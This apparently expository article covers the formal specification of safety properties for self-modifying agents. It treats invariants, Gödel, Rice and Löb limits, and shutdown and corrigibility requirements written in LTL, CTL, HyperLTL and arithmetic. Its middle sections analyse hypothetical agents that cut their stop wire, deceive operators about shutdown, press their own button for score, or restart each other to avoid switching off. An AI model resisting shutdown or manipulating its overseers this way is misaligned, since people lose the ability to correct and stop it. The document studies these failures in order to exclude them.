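# Formal specification of safety properties for self-modifying agents and the limits set by incompleteness

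## Safety properties, specification languages and the incompleteness theorems

Formal specification means stating what a program must and must not do in a specification language, a formal language with exact rules of meaning, so that people or machines can prove that the program complies. Engineers mostly apply it to programs whose code does not change. A self-modifying agent is a program that acts on an environment and can replace some or all of its own code. A requirement that covers only the agent's current code stops applying at the first replacement, so the requirement must also cover every successor, meaning every program that the agent installs in its own place or builds to act for it.

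Proofs about programs are written in a theory, which is a set of axioms with rules of inference. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel published a proof that consistent theories of a very broad kind are incomplete, meaning that some sentences of arithmetic can be neither proved nor refuted in them. Incompleteness raises the questions of whether some agents are safe even though a given theory contains no proof of their safety, and whether an agent that relies on proofs in a theory can establish anything useful about a successor that relies on the same theory.

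### Runs, safety and liveness

One example is a program that drives a motor. It reads inputs one at a time, including requests to move and a stop signal, and it may replace its own code. The rule is that after a stop signal, neither the program nor any program it installs sends a motor command. The simplest version of the program has one bit of memory, a flag that starts at 0, and repeats a single step forever. In each step, it reads the next input. If the input is the stop signal, it sets the flag to 1. If the input is a request to move and the flag is 0, it sends a motor command.

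The standard definitions for such rules come from Alpern and Schneider (1985). *Defining Liveness* treats a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, where each state after the first results from a single action in the previous state. If a program halts, its last state repeats forever. A property is a set of runs, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

A safety property is, informally, a requirement that something bad never happens. The formal version turns on finite beginnings of runs. P is a safety property if every run σ outside P has some finite beginning that no continuation can rescue. With σᵢ for the first i states of σ, and β for any infinite sequence of states:

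σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P

The motor rule passes this test because any run that breaks it has a first step at which a motor command follows a stop signal, and nothing later can undo that step. Alpern and Schneider's examples include mutual exclusion (two processes are never in their critical sections at the same time) and partial correctness (a program never halts with a wrong result).

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. Formally, P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be extended to a run in P, so no finite sequence can show that P has been violated. An example is "The program eventually acknowledges every stop signal". A program that has sent no acknowledgement after a million steps may still send one at the next.

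Many ordinary requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Total correctness, for instance, combines partial correctness, which is a safety property, with termination, which is a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, their proof takes the smallest safety property S that contains P and intersects it with the set of runs that are in P or outside S. The split matters for the motor because a program that never sends a command obeys the stop rule, so the liveness part of the specification has to cover the controller's useful behavior.

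Safety and liveness also need different proofs. Proving liveness requires a well-foundedness argument, typically a ranking function, which is a quantity that decreases as the program runs and cannot decrease forever. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (2023) classes ranking functions among the heavier verification methods, and invariants among the simple ones that suffice for safety.

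### Proving the rule for a program that stays the same

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. By induction, it holds in every state of every run. If the invariant implies a safety rule, the rule also holds in every state.

For the motor program, let h mean that a stop signal has arrived, f that the flag is 1, and m that the latest step sent a motor command. The rule forbids h and m together. Oddly, "not both h and m" will not serve as the invariant. Consider a state in which h is true while f and m are false. The rule holds there, yet on a request to move the next step sends a command and breaks it. The program never actually reaches this state, but the induction has to cover every state that satisfies the condition, reachable or not. So the proof needs something stronger:

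if h then f; and if h then not m.

At the start h is false, so the condition holds. Suppose the condition holds after step n. If h is false after step n+1, the condition still holds, so suppose h is true. If the stop signal arrived during step n+1, the program set the flag to 1 on reading it. If the signal arrived earlier, the flag was already 1 by assumption, and no line of the program sets it back to 0. In both cases the flag is 1 when the program reaches the line that sends motor commands, and that line acts only when the flag is 0. So m is false, and the condition holds after step n+1.

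### Where self-modification breaks the proof

That argument used two facts about the program's text: no line resets the flag, and the only line that sends commands checks the flag first. Once the program can replace its code, the code becomes a fourth component of the state, c, alongside h, f and m, and step n+1 runs the program that c holds after step n. The starting case still holds, but the induction fails because it relies on the claim that "no line of the program ever sets it back to 0", and a different program may now be running.

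An ordinary upgrade can break the rule. Suppose a successor differs from the original only in having a faster input routine and, like the original, sets its flag to 0 when it starts. If the stop signal arrived before the swap, resetting the flag erases the record of it, and the motor turns at the next request to move.

The repair is an extra condition on c. Call a set G of programs closed if every program in it, starting from any state in which "if h then f" holds, does the following in one step: it keeps "if h then f" true, it sends no motor command once a stop signal has arrived, and it leaves in place only a program that also belongs to G. The new invariant is:

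c belongs to G; if h then f; and if h then not m.

If the original program belongs to G, the invariant holds at the start and, by the definition of a closed set, still holds after every later step, whichever member of G is running. If the agent can also start programs on other machines, the state must include all the running programs, and each of them must belong to G.

The definition of G mentions G, but this circularity is harmless because a designer first picks a set and then checks that it is closed. The set might contain only the original program, which permits no change, or a hundred approved versions. Any union of closed sets is closed, so a largest closed set exists. A larger G gives the agent more room to improve but makes it harder to tell whether a proposed successor is a member. Designs for safe self-modification differ largely in how they choose G and test membership. Some avoid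 part of the problem by moving the flag and the check into a monitor, a component the agent cannot rewrite, so that the facts about the text that the simple proof relied on stay true.

### Expressive languages and automatic checking

How much of this work a machine can do depends on what the language and the model of the program can express. With h, f and m, the unchanging motor program has eight possible states. A checker that starts from the initial state and follows every possible input finds that the program reaches only three of them: no stop signal yet and no command just sent, no stop signal yet and a command just sent, and stopped with the flag set and no command. None of these breaks the rule, so the check is complete without anyone having to devise an invariant.

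Exhaustive search of this kind works for any finite-state model. It can also check the richer requirements stated in temporal logics, which are languages with operators such as "always" and "eventually". On a finite model the search always ends, but it can be impractically long. A program with n bits of memory can have 2ⁿ states, and 300 bits already allow more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. The search also works for a limited form of self-modification. If c ranges over a list of k approved programs, each with no memory beyond the flag, there are at most 8k states to visit. If c may be a program of any length, there are infinitely many states, and the search may never end.

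Reasoning about infinitely many states requires a language with numbers, and in some such languages the reasoning can still be fully automated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the example of Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. This theory is complete, meaning that it proves or refutes every sentence of its language, and an algorithm can tell which. It can express a requirement such as "the number of motor commands never exceeds the number of requests", but it is too weak to describe an arbitrary program.

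Arithmetic with both addition and multiplication can describe any program, using a coding that Gödel devised. Richard Zach explains it in detail in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*. Gödel assigned a number to each symbol, for instance 1 to the symbol 0 and 3 to the symbol f, which means "the next number after". He then coded a string of symbols by using their numbers as the exponents of successive primes and multiplying the results. The string f0, which stands for the number one, becomes 2³ × 3¹ = 24. The same method codes a program's state as a number and a finite run as a single larger number. A mechanical check of bounded length can then determine whether a given number codes a correct run of program p for n steps. Gödel proved that every relation of this mechanical kind can be defined using only natural numbers, addition,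 multiplication and logic. The hard part was coding sequences, for which he used the Chinese Remainder Theorem. He did this after John von Neumann asked him in 1930 whether the unprovable sentences could be sentences of number theory.

This expressive power rules out the automatic check. Robinson arithmetic (Q) has only seven axioms, which cover zero, successor, addition and multiplication. If a consistent theory contains Q and a computer can recognise its axioms, then the theory is incomplete and no algorithm can tell which sentences it proves.

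### The logical form of a safety claim

If a program and its inputs are fixed, a computer can test whether state number n is bad by running the program for n steps and checking. "The bad state never occurs" is therefore equivalent to "every number n passes the test". Logicians call a sentence of this form a Π1 sentence.

Unknown inputs do not change the form of the claim. It becomes "for every n and every string of n inputs", and strings can be coded as numbers. Self-modification does not change the form either, although it makes the invariant harder to find. A processor that fetches and carries out instructions is a fixed machine, and the agent's code is data in its memory, so the run of an agent that rewrites itself is as computable as the run of one that never does.

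If a Π1 sentence is false, simulation will eventually reach the violation, but no amount of simulation can confirm a true one. "Every request is eventually met" is a Π2 sentence, because it means "for every request there is a later step at which the program meets it", which has a "there is" inside the "for every". A finite run can neither confirm nor refute it.

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026), a paper on the gatekeeping of AI agents, proves that the safety of programs is Π1-complete and that response, the requirement that every input receives an answer, is Π2-complete. "Complete" here means that every question of the given form can be translated into a question about some program, so no simpler description exists. A hypothetical device that could tell whether any given program halts could decide safety but not response. The safety-progress hierarchy, an older ranking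 used in verification, also places safety on its first level and response on its second.

The same theorem puts confidentiality at the harder level, which is less expected, since "do not leak the secret" sounds like a plain prohibition. Confidentiality requires the complete public output to be the same for either value of a secret bit. The proof wraps an arbitrary program p in another program. For one value of the secret, the wrapper publishes zeros forever. For the other, it runs p on the inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and publishes one zero after each valid answer. The two outputs agree exactly when p answers every input, so a test for confidentiality would also be a test for response. Although it is phrased as a ban, confidentiality is not a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because it compares two runs and their properties apply to one run at a time.

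### Gödel's two theorems

Let F be a consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms a computer can recognise. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, as J. Barkley Rosser strengthened it in 1936, implies that some sentence in the language of F is neither provable nor refutable in F. Gödel's original proof needed a stronger assumption than consistency, namely that F never proves "some number has property A" while refuting A for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on.

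The proof constructs a sentence G for which F proves that G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F. If F proved G, some number would code that proof. F could prove this by calculation, so it would also prove the negation of G, which is impossible if F is consistent. F therefore does not prove G, and since G holds exactly when F does not prove it, G is true.

G is a Π1 sentence, the same form as the claim that a motor controller never breaks its rule. Equations with whole-number coefficients give a plainer example. It is easy to prove that x² + y² = 3 has no whole-number solution. If F proves no false sentence of the form "some number passes this test", then some other equations also have no whole-number solution, but F cannot prove that they have none.

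A statement is unprovable only relative to a theory. Goodstein's theorem is that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, all eventually reach 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using methods stronger than those of Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order theory of whole numbers, which adds a principle of induction to Q. Almost forty years later, Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that the theorem has no proof in Peano arithmetic.

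Q refutes every false Π1 sentence, including every false safety claim, because a calculation that ends in a violation is a refutation. So if F can neither prove nor refute that a program is safe, the program is safe. F itself cannot prove the program safe this way, because it would have to prove that it does not refute the safety claim. An inconsistent theory refutes everything, so such a proof would amount to a proof of F's own consistency.

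Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof. If F is consistent and contains slightly more arithmetic than Q, then F does not prove the sentence that expresses F's consistency. Peano arithmetic, for example, does not prove "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in Peano arithmetic". Gerhard Gentzen proved that sentence in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic.

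According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem depends on how "provable" is written as a formula. Rosser's proof used an artificial version that counts a proof of a sentence only if no proof of its negation has a smaller code. For a consistent theory, this version picks out the same sentences as the ordinary one, yet F can prove "F is consistent" when consistency is expressed in Rosser's terms. A specification that mentions provability therefore has to give the exact formula for it.

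### Rice's theorem

Gödel's theorems concern sentences and proofs. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, studied what an algorithm can determine about a program's behaviour from the program's text. He considered programs that list numbers and proved that if some of the sets they can list have a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether the set it lists has that property.

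"The number 13 never appears" is such a property. If 13 stands for a motor command after a stop signal, then no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into those that obey the motor rule and those that break it. There is also a direct proof. For any program a, we can write a controller that runs a and, if a halts, waits for the stop signal and then turns the motor. This controller is unsafe exactly when a halts, so a perfect safety checker could also determine which programs halt, which no algorithm can do.

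Rice's theorem covers questions about a program's behaviour, not its text. It is easy to check whether a program contains the instruction that sends motor commands, and a program without that instruction is safe. Rice remarked that there will be "special methods for particular functions". But restricting the programming language helps less than one might hope. Rice proved the same result for programs that give an output on every input, and noted that it extends to the primitive recursive functions, which programs can compute using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start.

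A computer can list all the programs that ever output 13 by running every program in parallel and recording each one that does, but no computer can list all the programs that never output 13. Rice's paper also explains this difference. It shows that no computer can list the programs whose output sets belong to a given class if that class contains some finite set but omits a larger set that includes it. The class of sets without 13 meets this condition because it contains {5} but omits {5, 13}.

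### Löb's theorem

A theory F is sound if it proves only true sentences, which is a stronger condition than consistency. The language of F cannot express this soundness as the single sentence "everything provable in F is true", because, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski, it contains no formula that defines its own truth. The nearest substitute is a list of statements of the form "if φ is provable in F, then φ", one for each formula φ. This list is the soundness schema, also known as a reflection principle.

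*Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) shows that if F proves "if φ is provable in F, then φ", then F proves φ. The converse is trivial, so F proves this soundness statement for exactly the sentences that it proves. The paper began from Henkin's narrower question of whether a sentence that expresses its own provability is provable (it is). Henkin, who refereed the paper, suggested the general form.

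Suppose φ is the statement "the new motor controller never breaks the stop rule". By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic proves "if Peano arithmetic proves φ, then φ is true" only if it already proves φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem follows when φ is replaced with 0 = 1. A consistent theory does not prove 0 = 1, so it cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which is equivalent to the statement that the theory is consistent.

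### Unprovable, undecidable, and unable to prove its own soundness

Logicians use "undecidable" both for a single sentence that a theory neither proves nor refutes and for a class of questions that no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Only the second use avoids confusion in discussions of programs, because the two conditions behave differently.

Any yes-or-no question about one particular program is decidable. If the question is whether the program is safe, either an algorithm that always answers "safe" or one that always answers "unsafe" is correct, even if nobody knows which. A sentence that F cannot prove becomes provable once it is added to F as an axiom. By contrast, no consistent extension of Q in the same language is decidable, however many axioms are added.

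For every sound theory whose axioms a computer can recognise, there are safe programs that the theory cannot prove safe. A computer can list the proofs of such a theory. If the theory proved the safety of every safe program, the list of proofs would yield a list of all safe programs, and Rice showed that no such list exists. Particular agents can still be proved safe. A designer who writes the motor program with a one-line invariant in mind has a proof of its safety.

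A third condition is a theory's inability to prove its own soundness, which can matter even when the other two conditions cause no trouble. An agent that works in Peano arithmetic can prove ten thousand successors safe if each is a fixed program with a short safety proof. But if a successor will itself install whatever Peano arithmetic proves safe, the obvious argument for approving it requires the general statement that whatever Peano arithmetic proves safe is safe. By Löb's theorem, Peano arithmetic does not prove that statement. Set theory does, because it proves Peano arithmetic sound. An agent that works in set theory can therefore approve a successor that relies on Peano arithmetic, but it has the same difficulty with a successor that relies on set theory.

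## A stop rule written in four specification languages

An agent could obey the motor rule and still cut the wire to its stop button, talk its operators out of pressing it, or build a second machine that ignores it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, drew up a fuller list of requirements. They call a system corrigible if it cooperates with its makers' attempts to correct it, and they studied the simplest correction, a button that shuts the agent down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five requirements roughly as follows:

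1. The agent shuts down when asked.
2. It does not prevent the request.
3. It does not provoke the request.
4. It builds only successors that also shut down when asked.
5. Otherwise it pursues its task.

Soares and colleagues worded the requirements as conditions on the agent's utility function, the numerical score whose expected value the agent maximises. For example, the function must give the agent no incentive to keep people from pressing the button. Under their best candidate, an agent whose button is pressed gets the score it could have expected if nobody had pressed it. Such an agent shuts down when asked, but it has odd incentives. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses its own button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so a press also gives it 10 and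 its expected score rises to 10. The agent would also not give up any expected score, however little, to make the machinery it programs respond to the button. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) argues that a different design meets the requirements, given three technical conditions, a favourable environment and some physical safeguards.

The formulas below describe behaviour, not incentives, and so follow Nayebi's wording.

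### Linear temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run at a time. Its formulas combine facts about states using "and", "or", "not" and operators on time. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", and X means "at the next step". A program satisfies a formula if all its runs do. With h for "a stop signal has arrived" and m for "the latest step sent a motor command", the motor rule is G(h → ¬m).

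For agents in general, let *req* mean that a shutdown request has arrived, which stays true once it is true, and let *off* mean that the agent is off. The natural first attempt at obedience is:

G(req → F G off)

After a request, the agent eventually goes off and stays off. This is a liveness property, because any finite run can continue with the agent off forever. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) uses a definition of this eventual kind and acknowledges that it lets an agent resist for a while, even by influencing the decision to shut it down. A deadline of three steps turns the requirement into a safety property:

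G(req → X X X off)

If a run breaks this formula, the agent is still on in some state at least three steps after the request, and nothing later can undo that. The deadline needs thought because, as Soares and colleagues point out, an agent in charge of heavy machinery might endanger people nearby if it let go of the controls at once.

LTL handles the second requirement less well. It can forbid a list of known tricks, such as cutting the wire, but not prevention in general. In an honest system, the operators are free to press the button or not, so only some runs contain a request. In a deceptive system, the agent has deceived the operators in a way that the recorded facts do not reveal, and no run contains a request. Every run of the deceptive system is also a run of the honest one, so the deceptive system satisfies every LTL formula that the honest one does. The same argument applies to provocation,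 except that every run of the second system contains a request.

The time needed to check an LTL formula against a finite model grows in proportion to the number of states and, in the worst case, exponentially with the length of the formula. These formulas are short, so the number of states matters more.

### Branching time

A branching-time logic describes the tree of possible continuations from each state. In computation tree logic (CTL), A means "on every continuation" and E means "on some continuation". Two new formulas become available:

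AG(¬req → EX req)

AG(¬req → EX ¬req)

The upper formula requires that, until a request arrives, the operators can always make one at the next step. A system with a cut wire fails it, and so does the deceptive system above if the deception rules out every run with a request. The lower formula requires that the operators can always refrain, so the agent never forces a request.

Both formulas concern only what is possible. If an agent deceives its operators so well that they would press the button in only one case in a million, a request is still possible and the agent passes. The CTL specification therefore rules out using force to prevent a request but allows most manipulation.

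Checking a CTL formula takes time proportional to the model's size times the formula's length. CTL*, which contains both LTL and CTL, is PSPACE-complete to check, as *A Temporal Logic for Hyperproperties* (2013) notes. The problem is therefore as hard as any that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and the known algorithms can take exponential time.

### Comparing runs

Whether an agent influenced a request depends on what would have happened otherwise, so a formula for influence has to mention at least two runs. Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider named such requirements hyperproperties. In *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (2014), Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues extended LTL to HyperLTL, whose formulas begin with quantifiers over runs, such as "for all runs π and π′". They explain that LTL, CTL and CTL* cannot express many hyperproperties because these logics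 refer to only one run at a time. CTL* has quantifiers over runs, but only one run is in scope at any point in a formula.

Their examples come from computer security. One policy, observational determinism, requires that any two runs that start with the same public inputs have the same public outputs throughout. Let *facts* stand for everything apart from the agent's conduct that bears on the operators' decision, including their own inclinations. The adapted formula would require any two runs with the same facts to have the same requests. But an agent that cuts the wire in the first step of every run satisfies this formula, because none of its runs contains a request.

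The comparison needs a baseline. Another of the security policies replaces all secret inputs with a dummy value and requires the public behaviour to stay the same. The counterpart here is a run in which the agent does nothing. Let *idle* mark such runs, and let φ W ψ mean that φ holds at least until ψ does, or forever if ψ never does. Then "does not prevent the request" becomes:

∀π ∀π′: idle(π′) → ((req(π′) → req(π)) W (facts(π) ≠ facts(π′)))

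As long as the facts agree, if the operators have asked the idle agent to stop, they have also asked the working agent to stop. Reversing the implication between the two requests gives the formula for "does not provoke the request". The designer has to add idle runs to the model, because an agent that always works has none, and without them both formulas hold trivially.

These formulas forbid too much. An agent that puts out a fire may prevent a stop request that the operators would have made if it had stayed idle. Soares and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that reassures its programmers by taking extra care to make a new subagent corrigible. The ban on provocation is worse, because operators ought to stop an agent when they see it doing damage. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops that ban because an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe may rightly encourage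 its own shutdown, and it limits the remaining rules to stated circumstances.

Clarkson and colleagues also show how to permit chosen leaks, such as a login screen revealing whether a password was correct. A designer could similarly count the agent's honest reports about its conduct among the facts. But once the working agent has reported anything that the idle agent did not, the formula imposes no further requirements, so it permits any later manipulation.

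Formulas whose only quantifiers are "for all runs" are fairly easy to check. A checker can run two copies of the system side by side, so a model with n states becomes one with n² pairs. Checking formulas that mix "for all" with "for some" takes far more computation. HyperCTL*, the branching version, allows these quantifiers anywhere in a formula, and its checking problem is TOWER-complete, according to *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL* is Even Harder* (2023). The running time is bounded only by a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the formula. *Model Checking Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2021) describes a further extension, HyperQCTL*, for which no checking algorithm exists even on finite models.

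A designer may also want to know whether any system could satisfy a list of requirements. No algorithm can decide this for all HyperLTL formulas. The difficulty comes from formulas in which "for some run" follows "for every run", so it does not affect the two formulas above.

### Arithmetic with program codes

The fourth requirement is about programs. LTL can express it for a fixed list of approved successors by naming each one. Alternatively, *off* can mean that the agent and everything it has built are off. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) uses this definition in its model of the shutdown problem. It works if the model includes every program the agent might start. It does not help with judging a new program from its code before it runs, or with copies that leave the modelled machines.

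First-order arithmetic can treat programs as numbers. Let Req(e, x, n) mean that a request has arrived by step n when program e runs on input x, and let Off(e, x, n) mean that e is off at step n. A computer can check either one by running e. Obedience with a deadline is:

Obeys(e): ∀x ∀n (Req(e, x, n) → Off(e, x, n + 3))

For successors, finite lines of descent can do the work of the closed sets in the previous section. Let Line(e, s) mean that there is a finite list of programs from e to s in which each program, on some input, builds the next. The list may contain e alone. Then:

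AllObey(e): ∀s (Line(e, s) → Obeys(s))

The programs that satisfy AllObey form the largest closed set for this rule. The formula covers unlimited generations, but it is still a Π1 sentence for each e. A violation consists of a list of programs, the inputs on which each built the next, and a step at which the last one should be off but is not. A single number can code a violation, and a computer can check the code, so AllObey(e) is true when no number codes a violation. Without the deadline, the formula becomes Π2.

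If the operators are modelled as a program, a step-by-step comparison of a working agent with an idle one also gives a Π1 sentence. The confidentiality requirement in the previous section was Π2 because its observer sees the order of the outputs but not their timing.

AllObey has a gap because it tests each program by itself. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) shows that agents that are safe on their own can be unsafe together. For example, two watchdog programs may each switch off within three steps of a request, but also restart the other whenever they find it off. A restarted program has no memory of past requests, so if one switches off slightly before the other, the pair keeps running. To exclude this, the formula must describe all the running programs as one system.

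The fifth requirement, that the agent does as well as possible while satisfying the others, is the hardest to specify. LTL can express "the agent eventually finishes every job unless a request arrives", but not that the agent does as well as possible. Arithmetic can express that no program satisfying the other requirements scores higher than e. If the scores are computable, this is a Π2 sentence, because refuting it requires showing that some higher-scoring program always satisfies the other requirements, which no finite run can establish.

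These arithmetic formulas are exact, but no algorithm evaluates all of them correctly. Adding a time limit makes an algorithm possible, but not necessarily a fast one. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* proves that any checker that is always right about the first T steps must spend roughly T steps on some short program. That program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so any early verdict is wrong. In a simulation with eight checkers and limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran the program for the full time limit correctly judged the program built to contradict it. Franco and Gershenson find that agent safety is PSPACE-complete when context, values and running time are bounded.

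### Languages for agents built on language models

LTL is also the usual choice for agents built on large language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls temporal logic the dominant specification language for these agents and notes that the models' randomness makes it harder to apply. An LTL rule must hold on every run, but an agent that samples its actions may be safe only with some probability. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) applies LTL to records of an agent's tool calls. *MENTOR* (2026) adds constraints on the arguments of each call and links every rule to its source sentence in a manual. Such rules could require approval before a tool call that installs a program, but they would not constrain what the program does afterwards.

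Self-modifying agents are now common enough to have their own surveys. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) defines a class of agents that repeatedly modify their own components, in some cases including the procedure that makes the modifications. Specification languages do not yet cover such agents. The closest is LAMB, introduced in *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025). It extends a branching-time logic about what groups of agents can bring about, so that formulas can also describe the effects of changing the system. These formulas can be checked in polynomial time. But the changes are updates to a finite model, and a finite list of updates cannot represent every program an agent will ever write.

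### Nayebi's separate utility terms

Nayebi's own proposal returns to utility functions. In each round of a game, the agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off. Its score is a weighted sum of five terms:

- Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or switching off.
- Switch access: a penalty for any change in the probability that the off switch works.
- Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 otherwise.
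- Low impact: a penalty for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
- Task: the ordinary reward, between −B and B.

The weights make the safety terms outweigh the task. If B is 1 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is also 1, the weights 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, and acting at once scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the best policy always waits.

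The proof is sound for one round, but part of the result follows from how the game is defined. The game replaces "shut down when asked" with "ask before every action". In the multi-round version, the rules end play whenever either party chooses "off", so every agent meets the shutdown condition. The action that creates a successor copies the agent's values into it by definition.

The guarantee for many rounds is also weaker than it looks. Its bound on the probability of a violation is the agent's learning and planning error multiplied by several factors, including 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹, where T is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. The proof also requires safety margins larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the weighted sum of the largest possible terms. The margin for low impact is at most the fourth weight, and the sum contains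 four weights at least that large, so γ must be below 1/9 unless the designer also clips the rewards. Even at γ = 1/9, the factor containing powers of 1/γ exceeds 400 million for ten rounds. The 1/9 limit is stricter than Nayebi's conclusion that suitable weights exist for γ up to 1/3 at best.

### Undecidability, oracles and finite horizons

An attacker might overwrite the five terms, so Nayebi also considers arbitrary agents. The set EVERBAD contains every pair of agent and environment with a positive probability of ever violating the requirements. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can decide membership in this set, using the same reduction from the halting problem as for motor controllers, with an agent that violates the requirements exactly when a given program halts.

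Nayebi also considers checkers that can consult an oracle, a hypothetical device that instantly answers any question of a certain kind. The oracle represents scalable oversight, in which AI systems help people judge the work of other AI systems, for instance by debating in front of a judge. EVERBAD is still undecidable for such a checker if the agents can consult the same oracle. The agents' access matters because a checker with a halting oracle could decide EVERBAD for ordinary programs, which have no oracle.

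The paper places the oracle version of EVERBAD at level Π(k+1) of the arithmetical hierarchy, where k is the level of the oracle, but it belongs at Σ(k+1). Σ sentences begin with "there is" and Π sentences with "for every", and "ever violates" means that there is a finite run with positive probability that ends in a violation. Nayebi's proof in fact puts the complement of EVERBAD, the set of safe pairs, at Π(k+1). The case without an oracle confirms the correction. If EVERBAD were both Σ1 and Π1, a computer could decide it by searching in parallel for a violation and for a proof of safety, but Nayebi proves that it is undecidable. The undecidability results still hold after the correction. Nayebi repeats the Π(k+1) claim in the workshop version of February 2026, which also adds a penalty for changing the agent's values and states that the framework is not a ready-made solution for current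 language models.

As a positive result, Nayebi states that a randomized algorithm can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within a finite horizon of H steps is exactly zero, if H is not too large. The algorithm runs the agent many times, adds noise to protect privacy, and answers "safe" if the average number of violations per run is below 1/4. But an agent that misbehaves in one run out of a hundred has an average near 0.01, so the algorithm would almost always call it safe.

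A better algorithm is unlikely to make the exact claim efficient to check. For any logical formula, we can build an agent that flips a coin to set each variable and misbehaves if the formula comes out true. The agent is perfectly safe exactly when no assignment makes the formula true. An efficient test for zero probability would therefore solve the satisfiability problem efficiently, which most complexity theorists believe is impossible. Sampling can still distinguish perfect safety from a sizeable risk. Without the noise, about 4,600 runs give a 99% chance of catching an agent that misbehaves once in a thousand runs.

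### What the formulas lose

The largest loss is that the formulas constrain the agent's behaviour but not its incentives. An agent that constantly searches for a way to disable its button, and never finds one, satisfies every formula above. Soares and colleagues wanted to exclude such an agent, and they thought it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot. Their broader account of corrigibility also requires the agent not to deceive its programmers, and to repair broken safety measures or at least report them. Nayebi restores part of the ban on deception, but none of the five requirements covers repair.

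Other losses come from poorly defined words. *Off* is a single fact in the formulas, but an agent halfway through constructing a building has no obvious off state. "Otherwise" in the fifth requirement does not specify how much time and effort an agent should spend on keeping its successors obedient, a question that Soares and colleagues left open. "At all costs" is a bad answer, since the agent might then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

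These losses came from deciding what to specify, not from incompleteness, which limits what a theory can prove. Tarski's theorem limits what a language can express, and it could have made the truthfulness term undefinable. Nayebi avoids this problem by restricting the agent's messages to a finite language about the current state and the agent's observations.

Incompleteness matters once the fourth requirement is written as AllObey(e). The formula expresses the requirement exactly, but no sound theory with recognisable axioms can prove every true case, as with the simpler safety claims in the previous section.

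## Small programs whose safety is true but unprovable

The general argument shows that every sound theory fails to prove the safety of some safe programs, but it doesn't identify a specific one. For ZFC, the axioms of set theory that underlie most of modern mathematics, a short construction gives an example.

### A controller that searches for a contradiction

A modified version of the motor program responds to a stop signal by going through all finite strings of symbols, one per step, and checking whether each is a correct proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of ZFC. The check is mechanical, because every line of a proof must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a fixed rule. If a string passes, the program sends a motor command. Otherwise it moves on to the next string.

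The program can break the stop rule only if such a proof exists, so it is safe exactly when ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves this equivalence by simple reasoning about the program's text. If ZFC also proved the program safe, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out for any consistent theory of this kind. So if ZFC is consistent, the program is safe, but ZFC does not prove that it is.

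*The Busy Beaver Competition* (Michel 2009) describes a variant that does not need Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. A program M lists the theorems of ZFC and stops if it finds the statement "M never stops". If M did stop, ZFC would prove that M never stops. It would also prove that M stops, because the finished run is a proof. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove both, so M runs forever and ZFC does not prove that it does.

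Even if ZFC is consistent, it could still prove the controller unsafe when it is in fact safe. An appendix to *Curious properties of free hypergraph C*-algebras* (2018) explains how a theory can wrongly prove that a program halts. The number of steps the program supposedly takes to halt is "nonstandard", meaning that it is none of 0, 1, 2 and so on. For instance, if ZFC is consistent, so is ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent", and this theory proves the controller unsafe. If ZFC is sound, it proves no such falsehood, and the controller's safety is independent of ZFC, meaning that ZFC neither proves nor refutes it.

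### Safety and liveness differ here

If a safety claim is false, a finite run of the program refutes it. A proof that the claim is independent of ZFC therefore also shows that the program is safe. For the same reason, people can rely on a proof of safety as long as the theory behind it is consistent. If the program were unsafe, the theory would contain a refutation as well as the proof.

Unlike these safety claims, a liveness claim can be false even when ZFC cannot refute it. For example, suppose a program acknowledges a stop signal only after finding a contradiction in ZFC. If ZFC is sound, the claim "the program eventually acknowledges the signal" is false, but ZFC can neither prove nor refute it.

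### From 7,910 states to 215

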